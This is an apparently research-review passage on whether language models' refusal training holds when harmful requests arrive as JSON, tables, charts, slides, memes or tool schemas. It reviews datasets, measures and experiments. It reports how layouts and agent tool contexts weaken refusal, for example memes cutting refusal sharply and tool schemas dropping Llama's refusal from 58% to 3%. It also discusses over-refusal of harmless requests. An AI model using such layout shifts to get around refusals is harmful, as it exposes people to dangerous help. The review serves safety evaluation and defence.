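# Do AI models still refuse when a request arrives in an unusual document layout?

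## Refusal training, document layout and how transfer is tested

A large language model refuses when it declines a request, usually because an answer could help someone do harm. Models trained only to predict text do not refuse consistently, so developers teach them to afterwards with examples and rewards. The prompts in those examples mostly read like messages a person would type into a chat window.

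Besides chat messages, people give models JSON records (JSON is a text format that stores data as named fields), descriptions of software tools, forms, spreadsheets, diagrams, slides and photographs of printed pages. Any of these can contain the same request as an ordinary sentence, in a different layout. Layout means how the content is arranged, as distinct from its words and their meaning. Whether a model that refuses the sentence also refuses the same request in a table depends on how broadly its refusal training generalizes, so this section begins with the training procedure.

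### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining comes first. The network processes a very large and varied body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Supervised fine-tuning follows: developers collect prompts, attach to each the response they want, and adjust the network until it gives those responses a high probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the usual objective, which in plain notation is

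Loss = −(mean over pairs (x, y) in D) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the wanted response and yₜ is the t-th token of y. The dataset D contains ordinary instructions paired with answers and toxic prompts paired with refusals. According to earlier work that the paper cites, making about 5% of the dataset refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

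The harmless prompts in refusal training matter as much as the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) weights the loss on refusals to harmful prompts by α and the loss on answers to harmless prompts by 1 − α, so a larger α makes the model safer but somewhat less useful. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) gives an idea of the extreme case, in which models are fine-tuned only on refusals. Its fine-tuned models declined 93–100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones, depending on the model and topic.

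After the supervised stage, developers usually train the model further on comparisons or scores. Preference training uses better and worse responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward function scores them. Different training methods may produce different internal mechanisms, so *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares plain supervised training, supervised training with written-out reasoning, and a preference method.

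OpenAI describes one such pipeline in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The company first shows a reasoning model the prompt together with OpenAI's written policy and records the model's reasoning and answer. It then discards unsafe answers and trains on the rest, with the policy text removed from the prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each response between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is the product h × s. An unsafe answer therefore gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, while a partial answer that stays within the policy can still score well.

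OpenAI moved away from plain refusal training because a binary rule, answer or refuse, had proved brittle. Its earlier model o3 answered a request in terse technical wording but refused one that asked for the same information in more openly suspicious wording. The two requests differed in phrasing, so the example doesn't show how tables or slides affect refusals. It is relevant to layout because it shows that a trained refusal can depend on features of the prompt other than the information requested.

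None of these objectives contains a term for layout. Each is an average over the prompts the developers collected. If the safety data contain no tables, a model that refuses to fill in harmful tables has the same loss as one that fills them in. Which model training produces then depends on how the network generalizes.

Safety training may generalize well. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), it carried over to tasks with new documents and tool expressions and to equivalent wordings of a permission. But *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) found that models trained to imitate a safe teacher did so less well on new tasks than models trained to imitate an unsafe one, although both had fitted their teachers about equally well in training. Companies do not disclose the training data of released models, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out, so outsiders have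 to test the models to find out how well their safety training generalizes.

### One request in six layouts

A harmless request serves to show what such a test would vary. Someone's Python program has frozen and they want to end it.

| Layout | The request |
|---|---|
| Sentence | How do I end a Python process that has frozen on my Linux laptop? |
| JSON record | `{"task": "end process", "program": "Python", "state": "frozen", "system": "Linux"}` |
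| Table row | End process, Python, Frozen, Linux (under the headings Task, Program, State, System) |
| Flowchart | A box "Python process frozen on Linux", an arrow, a box "How to end it?" |
| Slide bullet | "How to end it", under the title "Frozen Python process on Linux" |
| Image of text | A screenshot of the sentence in the first row |

A competent assistant would give much the same advice in all six cases, which is to find the process ID and send the process a signal to stop.

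Several other properties of a request can change while its layout stays the same. Translating the sentence into Spanish changes the language. "My Python script hangs, what's the command to kill it?" changes the wording and adds the verb "kill", which might lead an over-cautious model to refuse. Replacing each letter with another according to a fixed key changes the encoding. A screenshot of the sentence changes the modality, the channel through which the words arrive. A photograph of the table changes both modality and layout. A flowchart changes the layout, and also changes the modality if it reaches the model as a picture rather than as a few lines of text in a diagram language.

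Strictly, the JSON record in the table is a poor match for the sentence, because it drops "How do I" and leaves the reader to infer that it is a question. A model that treats the two differently may be reacting to the missing question wording rather than the JSON syntax. Putting the whole sentence, unaltered, into a single field named "request" would isolate the effect of the syntax, but it would be a weaker test of layout, because real forms and spreadsheets split content across fields. It is best to run both versions, since the single-field one gives a cleaner comparison and the one with split content is more realistic.

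### Mismatched generalization and equal meaning

The standard name for this worry is mismatched generalization, a term from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. It describes an input that lies outside the safety training data but within the much broader pretraining data, so the model can respond but hasn't learned to refuse. The paper's examples of what safety training might have missed include requests for output in an unusual format such as JSON. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same idea as overfitting to a limited set of safety examples.

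This category is very wide, covering not only layout but also rare languages, ciphers and subjects absent from the safety data. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) narrow it by holding meaning fixed. They start with a one-to-one link M between two sets of inputs, such as a set of sentences and their translations. The link is structural if every pair it joins is equivalent in meaning, which requires that the two inputs convey the same core meaning and that both are harmful or both harmless. A clearly specified transformation or a numerical measure of similarity can show that the core meaning is the same. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to any input guarantees a safe response to its partner.

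Solving the problem for a class of links, such as all translations, means being M-link safe for every link in the class. The strong form of the goal requires safety across everything with the same meaning. Broomfield and colleagues consider this too much to tackle at once, so they propose a weak form limited to failures that people can explain and that recur across models and across many harmful goals. In their experiments, they vary conversation turns, images and language, and they try a safeguard that rewrites inputs as plain English. They don't test tables or tool schemas, but their definition already covers both.

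A model that refuses every input, including the Python question, is M-link safe. So is a model that complies with every harmful request in both versions, because the guarantee applies only when the model gives a safe response, and this model never does. The definition measures only consistency across layouts, so it needs to be used with other measures. It also fits poorly with some of the cases that Wei and colleagues had in mind. Asking for an answer in JSON adds an instruction, and it is debatable whether the request still means the same thing.

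### The measures

The refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that the model declines. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares two languages by subtracting the refusal rate in Somali from the rate in English on the same 100 prompts. The same method can compare layouts, by subtracting the refusal rate for requests in tables from the rate for the same requests written as sentences. If the difference is positive for harmful requests, the model refuses them more often when they are written as sentences.

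Over-refusal is the refusal rate on requests that deserve an answer. Anthropic's June 2026 account of its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 defines it as refusing to respond to benign prompts. The rate depends on which prompts are counted. XSTest, a common test set, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) computes over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts alone. A gap in refusal between layouts is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate. If a table lowers refusal of harmful and harmless requests alike, the model has become more compliant in general, but if refusal falls only on the harmful ones, something has specifically damaged its ability to tell the two apart.

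Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer, as scored by a judge, usually another model. It is not 100% minus the refusal rate, because a model that doesn't refuse may still misread the input, answer off topic or give a safe partial answer. The threshold for success varies. Broomfield and colleagues use a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1, and they count an attack as successful if any of several runs scores above zero. Others use a yes-or-no classifier.

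Judges agree much better on refusal than on harm. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges gave the same refusal label to 97.9% of 2,376 responses from Gemini, yet swapping one judge for the other moved the overall rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. This is a good reason to use refusal as the primary outcome, provided the detector is sound. Simple detectors that look for stock openings such as "I can't" are unreliable. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports one set of answers that scored 53.5% refusal by opening phrases and 97.5% by a trained classifier. Structured output makes such errors more likely, because a model can refuse by leaving a JSON field empty and giving its reason in the next one, which a phrase-matcher would record as an answer.

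A hosted system may block a request with a separate filter before or after the model responds. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logs these blocks separately from the model's own refusals and counts a refusal only when two judges agree. Training models to give safe partial answers also makes refusal a less complete measure of safety. A recent model might refuse harmful requests laid out as slides less often than those written as sentences, yet still reveal nothing dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate, the share of responses that OpenAI's policies do not disallow, as its main metric and also assesses over-refusal.

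A matched pair is two inputs that ask for the same thing and differ in one property. Pairing gives a sharper test than comparing two overall rates, because, as *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) explains, prompts that receive the same label under both conditions carry no information about the difference. The exact McNemar test uses only the pairs that flipped. Let b be the number that the model refused only as a sentence and c the number that it refused only as a table, with n = b + c and m the smaller of the two. If layout made no difference, each flip would be a coin toss, and the two-sided p-value is

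p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

with a ceiling of 1, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Take 100 pairs with ten flips one way and two the other. The gap is eight points and p is about 0.04. With nineteen flips against eleven the gap is again eight points, but p is about 0.20, because the model is changing its answer a lot in both directions. Published rates alone would not distinguish these cases, so the flip counts are worth having.

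The remaining measures look inside the model. At each layer a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, its activations. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and for harmless requests:

r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, estimate r on one set of requests, then score each new request by h · r / ‖r‖, which measures how far its activations h lie along r. AUROC summarizes how well these scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

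The direction is a convenient probe but probably not the whole mechanism of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction is enough. Researchers also extract the direction in different ways, and some average over requests that the model actually refused rather than over harmful ones. If a layout lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, because harmful and harmless requests would remain just as separable, even if the model stopped refusing altogether. A study therefore needs to measure both AUROC and the refusal rate.

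### Five explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a model refuses harmful sentences and complies with the same requests as tables or schemas. At least five accounts would fit.

The simplest explanation for weaker refusal in an unusual layout is that the safety data did not include that layout. If so, the gap should be widest for layouts that are common in pretraining text but rare in safety data, and adding examples of the layout to the safety data should close it. Experimenters can then check whether the improvement transfers by testing on a held-out layout, one that they kept out of training. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, argue that unusual forms which appear in training only with harmful requests become signals for refusal in themselves. So if coverage is the problem, adding only harmful requests in tables should also make the model refuse more harmless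 ones, and the fix should require examples of both.

A model may also refuse less often because it fails to understand the input, and the drop in refusal would then be weak evidence about safety. In that case, ability should fall together with refusal. The model should do badly on the frozen Python process in the same layout, and its answers to harmful requests should miss the point, so attack success should rise much less than refusal falls. Models that read the layout better should show a smaller gap. This is almost the opposite of mismatched generalization, in which the model can still respond to the request.

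Pan and colleagues suggest a third possible explanation for tool descriptions. Training in tool use repeatedly pairs structured schemas with taking action, so the structure might become a cue to execute that weakens refusal. If so, a schema full of meaningless names should still weaken refusal, and the same description as a plain list should weaken it much less. Tables and slides should have little effect, because no training has tied them to tool calls. This explanation predicts weaker refusal only in layouts that other training has tied to taking action, whereas the missing-coverage explanation predicts it in any layout that the safety data left out.

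The pressure to complete a form comes more from the required answer format than from the layout of the request. If the instructions allow only a letter, a number or a value for each field, a model cannot refuse without breaking them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studies this with multiple-choice questions and traces the drop in refusals to the instruction about the answer's format. If the paper is right about the general mechanism, a JSON request that lets the model answer in prose should draw normal refusals, while an ordinary sentence that demands a one-letter reply should not. Adding an explicit option to decline should bring back many of the refusals.

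One possible explanation is that any rewording can change whether a model refuses, and a new layout is just another form of rewording. The o3 example makes this hard to dismiss. If so, ordinary paraphrases should change about as many decisions as tables do, the changes should go in both directions, and no layout should be consistently worse than the others across models. Comparing a sentence with a table cannot rule out this explanation unless the study also compares the sentence with a paraphrase.

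These explanations can all apply to the same input. A tool schema with compulsory fields may be rare in safety data, hard to read, suggestive of action and difficult to refuse within. An overall drop in refusal on realistic agent inputs therefore does not show which explanations are correct. Researchers can tell them apart by making small changes to the input, each of which should affect refusal under only some of the explanations.

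### When layout counts as a shift of its own

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives later. Saying that layout is its own kind of shift, separate from language and encoding, is a stronger claim than saying that models fail to refuse some harmful requests formatted as tables. Four tests seem reasonable for the stronger claim.

To isolate the effect of layout, matched pairs must keep the same words in the same language, and the effect should be larger than a plain paraphrase produces. Pan and colleagues come close to this for tool descriptions. They flatten a JSON schema into text by removing the syntax, nesting, type declarations and required-field markers, while keeping the tool's name, its function and the meaning of its arguments. The match is still imperfect, since a type declaration carries a little information. The test should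 also include a harmless version of every pair, for the reason given under over-refusal.

**Whether a layout effect survives controls for reading, length and image attachment.** Reading is the easiest to check. Researchers can ask the model to copy out the request or do a harmless task in the same layout, then look separately at the cases where it can. Schemas and forms are long, so researchers also need to control for length, which they can do by padding the plain version with neutral text.

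In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attach the same uninformative blank picture to every prompt and find that on several models this alone raises refusal of borderline but harmless requests by tens of points. An experiment that compares typed text with a screenshot therefore mixes the effect of the screenshot's content with the effect of attaching an image. If the content lowers refusal and the attachment raises it, the two effects may cancel and the experiment may appear to show no difference. Adding a third condition, typed text plus a blank image, separates them. Zhang and colleagues also collect all conditions of a comparison in one run, because hosted models do not give identical answers from one day to the next, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

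Any change to the input changes a model's activations, so finding that they change with layout does not by itself show that layout has a separate effect inside the model. To show that, the change must have a consistent direction that is related to refusal and differs from what translation or paraphrase produces. Pan and colleagues average the difference in activations between the schema-formatted and flattened versions of the same input, compare the result with the refusal direction and with random directions, and then intervene on the activations to see whether behaviour changes. A further step would be to compare the result with the change produced by translation, which would help show whether the effect of layout is separate.

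One way to test whether layout is a separate weakness is to train a model on translations, paraphrases and ciphers, then check whether this also restores refusal in tables. If it did, layout would look like one symptom of a general weakness, and developers would hardly need to treat it separately. If the gap in tables persisted, the case for a separate axis would be much stronger. This inference holds only when the training has demonstrably worked on the shifts it targeted. A training run that fails to restore refusal in either Somali or spreadsheets may just have been too weak.

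## How well safety data and benchmarks cover diagrams, charts, slides and spreadsheets

If missing coverage explains weaker refusal, then tables, charts, diagrams and slides must be rare in the data that developers use to teach and test refusal. Public datasets allow a partial check, because their creators usually publish the size, categories of harm and source of any images, but they hardly ever count layouts. A layout may occur in the data even if the description doesn't mention it, so these descriptions are weaker evidence of rarity than a count would be.

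### Text datasets

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audits two datasets that developers use to train guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts and responses for harm. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, about half of them refusals, and GR-Train has 43,074 examples with harmful prompts. The audit counts how refusal and harm labels combine but not how prompts are laid out, so its figures don't show whether either dataset contains prompts written as tables.

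The audit shows how a model can learn a rule from a gap in its training data. No refusal in WildGuardMix is labeled harmful. Feng and colleagues added refusal phrases to harmful responses and tested the guard trained on that dataset. In 37.7% of cases, at least one of three phrases changed the guard's verdict to harmless, compared with 0.7% for neutral sentences. Two guards trained on another dataset, Aegis2, or on data derived from it, failed in only about 5% of cases, close to their rates with neutral sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, added to vary what a safe answer looks like. WildGuardMix lacked a combination of labels rather than a layout, but a model might learn a similar shortcut from a training set in which every table is harmless.

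*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public sets of prompts that ask for malicious software. It records ten properties of each set, including size, licence and construction method, and classifies the prompts by modality, number of turns and style of elicitation. Layout is not among these properties, and the review excludes vision-language datasets.

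Young and Moody also warn that refusal rates from different prompt sets measure different things. In their unpublished benchmark, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but fewer of the matched requests for working code. The gap within a single model ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 points. So chart prompts that asked mainly for information would draw more refusals than JSON prompts that asked mainly for code, even if layout had no effect.

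### Image datasets

Vision-language models are language models that also take images as input. Their safety benchmarks rely heavily on synthetic pictures. Lee, Jang and colleagues compared five earlier benchmarks in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) and found that most use pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, sometimes together with rendered text (words supplied as an image). *DUAL-Bench* (2025) starts with about 12,000 harmful instructions, uses a model to write harmless versions, and converts both into images of text.

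Images in other safety datasets and benchmarks usually show scenes. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) pairs pictures from Google Images with text that is harmless on its own, as is the picture, but the combination is unsafe. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) specifies its input images with scene descriptions and prompts for an image generator. MSSBench, one of the tests in *SafeRI* (2026), checks whether a model changes its response to a query when the visual context makes the query unsafe.

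Safety datasets and benchmarks lack diagrams partly because image generators draw them badly. *UnifiedAttack* (2026) discards tasks that would need intricate flowcharts or dense labelled text, which it says diffusion models cannot produce reliably. Ordinary drawing software can produce them from a few lines of code, so using a different tool could remove this obstacle.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called VISAFE-DETECT from five image-safety datasets for their paper *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* Of its 2,417 harmful images, 86% are real photographs. This is not a reliable estimate for safety data generally, because one source, BeaverTails-V, supplied 1,995 of the images, while VLGuard supplied eight and HoliSafe one. The researchers also paired every image with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity in the scene, which would suit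 a bar chart or a slide badly.

Two datasets include technical or statistical graphics. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 440 items with images such as schematics, circuit diagrams and floor plans. It uses only images that no written description can replace, so there can be no plain-text control with the same meaning. *ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1.5 million synthetic charts, includes safety examples published in March 2026.

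| Dataset | Size | Source of images | Layouts in its description | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (training) | 21,286 responses to harmful prompts | No images | Text prompts and responses, layouts not counted | Feng and colleagues |
| GR-Train (training) | 43,074 examples with harmful prompts | No images | Text prompts and responses, layouts not counted | Feng and colleagues |
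| Thirteen malicious-code sets (testing) | 100 to 12,662 prompts each | No images | Text requests for code, layouts not counted | Young and Moody |
| RTVLM (testing) | 1,000 | Tool-generated images, common photographs | None named | Lee and colleagues |
| MMJ-Bench (testing) | 1,200 | Stable Diffusion, noise | Rendered text | Lee and colleagues |
| VLBreakBench (testing) | 3,654 | Stable Diffusion | None named | Lee and colleagues |
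| MM-SafetyBench (testing) | 5,040 | Stable Diffusion | Rendered text | Lee and colleagues |
| Arondight (testing) | 14,000 | Stable Diffusion | None named | Lee and colleagues |
| MemeSafetyBench (testing) | 50,430 | Real memes | Memes | Lee and colleagues |
| MSSBench (testing) | 1,960 | Safe and unsafe visual contexts | None named | *SafeRI* |
| DUAL-Bench (testing) | About 12,000 harmful instructions, plus harmless versions | Made from text | Rendered text | *DUAL-Bench* |
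| VISAFE-DETECT (analysis of model internals) | 2,417 harmful, 2,417 safe | Harmful set 86% real photographs | None named | Li and colleagues |
| VISAFE-EVAL (testing) | About 11,300 | Photographs, generated images, blanks, noise | Rendered text in three styles | Li and colleagues |
| VE-Safety (testing) | 440 | Real technical images | Schematics, circuit diagrams, floor plans | Zhang, Ge and colleagues |
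| ChartNet safety subset (both) | 7,000 training, 600 test | Charts drawn by code | Charts with typed questions | Kondic and colleagues |

Rendered text appears often, at least in benchmarks, so the premise that such formats are rare does not hold for it. One dataset covers charts and another covers technical diagrams. None of the descriptions mentions slides, spreadsheets, forms or requests in JSON, although a meme or web image could be a screenshot of one.

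### The safety examples in ChartNet

ChartNet is the clearest case of a dataset filling a gap in layout coverage. Kondic and colleagues list 17 earlier chart datasets, none of which has safety data. To create some, they selected charts on sensitive topics in areas such as health, finance and social issues. They then generated adversarial questions about the charts, in categories including hate, violence and political bias, and wrote one safe and one unsafe response to each question. Developers can use these response pairs for preference training.

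In these examples, the harm is mainly in the typed question, while the chart supplies the subject. A harmless equivalent is a sales chart next to the question "Which month was best?" Writing that question into the chart's title would be a different test, because the model would have to find the request inside the graphic. A model could learn from ChartNet to decline loaded questions about charts and still comply with a harmful request spread across axis labels.

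ChartNet's safety questions are all adversarial. Wu and colleagues' argument about unusual forms suggests that a model trained on charts only with hostile questions may start refusing ordinary ones. Developers could easily address this by mixing in harmless tasks from the rest of ChartNet, which has 1.5 million charts. The 7,000 safety training pairs equal less than half a percent of that number, and how many a developer would need is an open question. Kondic and colleagues' training experiments use only the four core tasks (turning charts into code, tables and summaries, and answering questions about them), so they do not show whether the safety pairs improve refusal.

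### What developers disclose

Developers usually publish a system card or model card describing the tests and safeguards for each major model. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra includes results on disallowed requests that combine text with images, a test OpenAI first used for ChatGPT Agent. Astra generally did better than its predecessor. It did worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI does not say whether the images are photographs, screenshots, charts or scanned forms. Its agent tests include conversations in which Astra can act through connected services. These presumably involve structured inputs, but OpenAI does not report results for those inputs separately.

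Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a change of −0.33% from Gemini 3.0 Pro in the safety of text responses to images. Google reports safety across languages separately but combines all kinds of image into one figure, so a model could improve on photographs and get worse on slides without any visible change in that figure.

Anthropic summarizes its July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 by policy area, such as child safety or user wellbeing, and separates single-turn from multi-turn conversations. For Claude Sonnet 5, it also tested malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents, which routinely handle files. On cyber test cases in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. This change may reflect a stricter threshold rather than better judgement, and it does not show whether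 file format mattered.

These companies describe their training data in even broader terms. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) mentions "demonstrations of correct refusal behaviors" without giving their format. In xAI's developer interface, the model also runs behind input filters and a fixed safety reminder, so outsiders who test it there measure those safeguards along with the trained refusal. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes filtering steps such as removing duplicates and harmful content, but these steps do not show how much of the remaining safety data consists of tables or slides.

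The rarity of charts and diagrams in public data is reasonable evidence about open models whose safety training draws on those data, but weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude, because the leading developers' training mixtures are private and unknown. Companies whose users often upload documents have good reason to include documents in safety training, and some may have done so for years.

### Refusal with memes and comics

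Lee and colleagues measured how memes affect refusal in May 2025. They took real memes from public collections and had GPT-4o write instructions to fit each one. They gave each instruction to fourteen open models, with 1 to 38 billion parameters, under three conditions: alone, with the meme, and after a first turn in which the model described the meme. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent.

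| Model | Refusal of harmful instructions, text only | With meme | After describing the meme | Harmless tasks completed, text only | With meme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.9 | 9.6 | 18.6 | 81.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.0 | 17.5 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.8 | 39.1 | 61.1 | 72.5 | 63.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 81.9 | 58.3 | 66.2 | 59.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90.2 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 87.6 | 91.9 |

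Adding the meme lowered refusal rates in all fourteen models, by 9 to 46 points and about 25 on average. Describing the meme first brought some refusals back in twelve models. General disruption from a confusing input cannot fully explain the drop. It fits the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which also got worse at harmless tasks with the meme, but InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed more harmless tasks with it and still refused fewer harmful ones.

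Qwen2.5-VL-3B also shows that a model that doesn't refuse a harmful task may still fail to complete it. With the meme, its rate of harmful responses rose from 30.0% to 70.5%, but it completed only 17.2% of the harmful tasks, up from 11.7%. Most of its responses were harmful in some way but did not carry out the instruction. The refusal rate alone would overstate the practical danger.

Over-refusal rates do not help much in interpreting the drop, because refusal of harmless instructions was already close to zero with text alone and had almost no room to fall. It stayed at or below 3% in every condition.

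Lee and colleagues ran a plain-text control, but it does not match the meme condition in meaning, because the typed instruction stays the same while the meme adds its own content, which is sometimes hateful or sexual. *COMIC* (2026) notes that harm in memes and text-heavy images often arises from layout, embedded text and context together, so even a careful transcript could lose part of it. The experiment also did not include a blank image. If merely attaching a picture raised refusal, as in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, then the content of the memes lowered refusal by more than the table suggests.

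The request was also a typed sentence in all three conditions, so the study measures the effect of an accompanying picture, not of a request laid out as a meme. Its models are small and now old, and the effect may have weakened since. In Li and colleagues' VISAFE-EVAL, five of the ten newer models refused over 90% of direct harmful requests whatever image came with them.

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) compares comics with a plain-text control and a text-only version of the stories. The text-only stories reproduced much of the weakening in safety alignment, which suggests that the narrative causes more of it than the drawn panels do.

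### Charts and diagrams

The closest measurement for charts tests whether models abstain when evidence is missing, rather than whether they refuse a request. In *Same Chart, Different Story*, Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 820 real charts to 12 vision-language models. In one task, the model had to choose which of two social groups a chart described, or abstain. Abstaining was the right response because no chart contained evidence for either group. But GPT-4o picked "low-income" for 87.0% of charts with a negative trend and 58.7% of charts with a positive one.

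This is a failure to decline an unanswerable question, which may have little to do with refusing harmful requests. The main comparison also tests wording rather than layout, because Rahman and colleagues keep the chart fixed and change the name of the group. To test layout, they would have to give the model the same figures in a sentence and see whether it abstained more often.

A refusal test on charts would also need to control how the model gets the request from the chart. *ChartAttack* (2026) points out that some chart questions depend on estimating values from the geometry, while others need only the labels. A harmful request written in the labels mostly tests whether the model can read text in an image. If part of the request depended on the height of a bar, a model that misjudged the height might not get the full request.

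Models have more trouble reading diagrams. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B on simple diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows. It did well on some features, such as the colour of an arrow, which it named correctly 80.6% of the time (guessing would give 12.5%). But it was right only 53.9% of the time about an arrow's direction and 55.9% of the time about whether a path of several steps existed, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

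A model that cannot follow arrows could still understand the flowchart about the frozen Python process, because it has only two boxes and their words make sense in either order. But a flowchart for resetting a router might have boxes that read "unplug", "wait" and "plug in", with only the arrows giving the order, and the model could describe that procedure backwards. If such a model answered a harmful flowchart, it might have failed to refuse only because it did not understand the procedure.

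Yoshida and colleagues report results that complicate this interpretation. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations and could recover the direction of an arrow, even though the model usually could not report it. The model had the information but failed to use it in its answer. They found the same pattern on flowcharts. In principle, then, a model might refuse because of content it cannot correctly describe, so a failed reading test does not prove that the harmful meaning had no effect.

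No published study appears to compare how often models refuse harmful requests in charts or diagrams with how often they refuse text that means the same thing. Such a test would be fairly easy to build for charts, since ChartNet already stores each of its core charts with the code and data table behind it. Researchers could present the same content as a picture, a table or a written summary and change little else.

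### Slides and spreadsheets

No published study seems to have compared how often models refuse a harmful request written as a sentence with how often they refuse the same request on a slide or in a spreadsheet. Research on these formats has addressed other questions.

*PresentBench* (2026) scores slide decks that models generate. One item in its rubric checks whether the finished deck is free of harmful or biased content, but it does not measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. *PreGenie* (2025), which presents a slide generator, warns that unsafe images in a source document may go straight into the slides and advises users not to supply any.

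*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests skill at business tasks in spreadsheets, and its answer to a checklist question about safeguards against misuse is "N/A". *OSGuard* (2026) covers accidents during harmless work. In one task, the user wants monthly totals, but the sheet already has a "Total" row with a wrong figure, and the agent has to notice the error. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in workspaces full of spreadsheets, presentations and PDFs, but the harmful instructions came from a third party, not the user.

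Results for JSON can safely fill this gap only for a small sheet that reaches the model as plain text. A JSON record puts each field name next to its value, but in a large spreadsheet the heading may be hundreds of rows away from the cell, and a formula may draw on another sheet. The rubric in *MBABench-2.0* (2026) penalizes hidden sheets, hidden rows, white text on a white background and links to other files. These features are a hazard for human readers, and they also make it unclear what the model receives. One program may pass hidden rows to the model while another drops them, so the same model could refuse a workbook in one product and process it in another. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) is about such differences in office documents.

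Tool training may also affect how models respond to JSON but not to spreadsheets. If Pan and colleagues are right that this training teaches models to treat schemas as a cue to act, weaker refusal with tool schemas would not imply weaker refusal with a budget or a timetable. Similarly, good refusal on ordinary JSON records would not show that a model can handle content scattered across cells.

Photograph tests are a poor substitute for slide tests because they usually put the harm in a scene, such as a weapon on a table, and the model has to recognize the object. A slide consists mostly of words. If the model reads them well, the refusal behavior it learned from text may work almost normally, even if the model fails to refuse harmful photographs. But a slide can also split a request between its title, its bullets and a picture, which photograph tests never check. *COMIC* notes that a harmless-looking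 image can become harmful when the user asks the model to do something specific with it, such as extract or translate one part. With slides, people will often type only "summarize this" or "finish the last bullet", so the model can detect the harm only by reading the slide.

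## Experiments with requests and tool descriptions in structured text

Structured text is much easier to test than slides or spreadsheets, so a few controlled experiments exist. A short program can convert a sentence to JSON and back without changing the words, and no image encoder comes between the request and the model.

A prompt can have structure in the request itself or in the context around it. A structured request puts what the user wants into fields. For example, a travel site might send the model a record with the city "Oslo" and the day "tomorrow" instead of the question "What will the weather be in Oslo tomorrow?" A structured context keeps the question as an ordinary sentence but surrounds it with structured material, such as JSON descriptions of the tools the model may call. A model might fail to refuse a harmful structured request because it has to assemble the meaning from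 separate fields. If only the context is structured, the harmful request is still a complete, ordinary sentence, which is the form safety training covers best, so any change in refusal must come from the surrounding material.

### One request in chat and in an agent

To study structured context, Pan and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a benchmark of tool-use scenarios, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each into a harmless counterpart with as few changes as possible. The scenario, task and available tools stayed the same, and the researchers checked every rewrite by hand. Because both requests in a pair come with the same tools, the tool list cannot be used to tell which one is harmful. The researchers computed refusal directions on 70% of the pairs and kept the other 120 for evaluation.

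Llama 3.1 8B received the requests in two settings, chat and agent. The chat input contained the model's default system prompt and the request. The agent input added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and the tool descriptions in JSON. Llama refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat and 3% in the agent setting.

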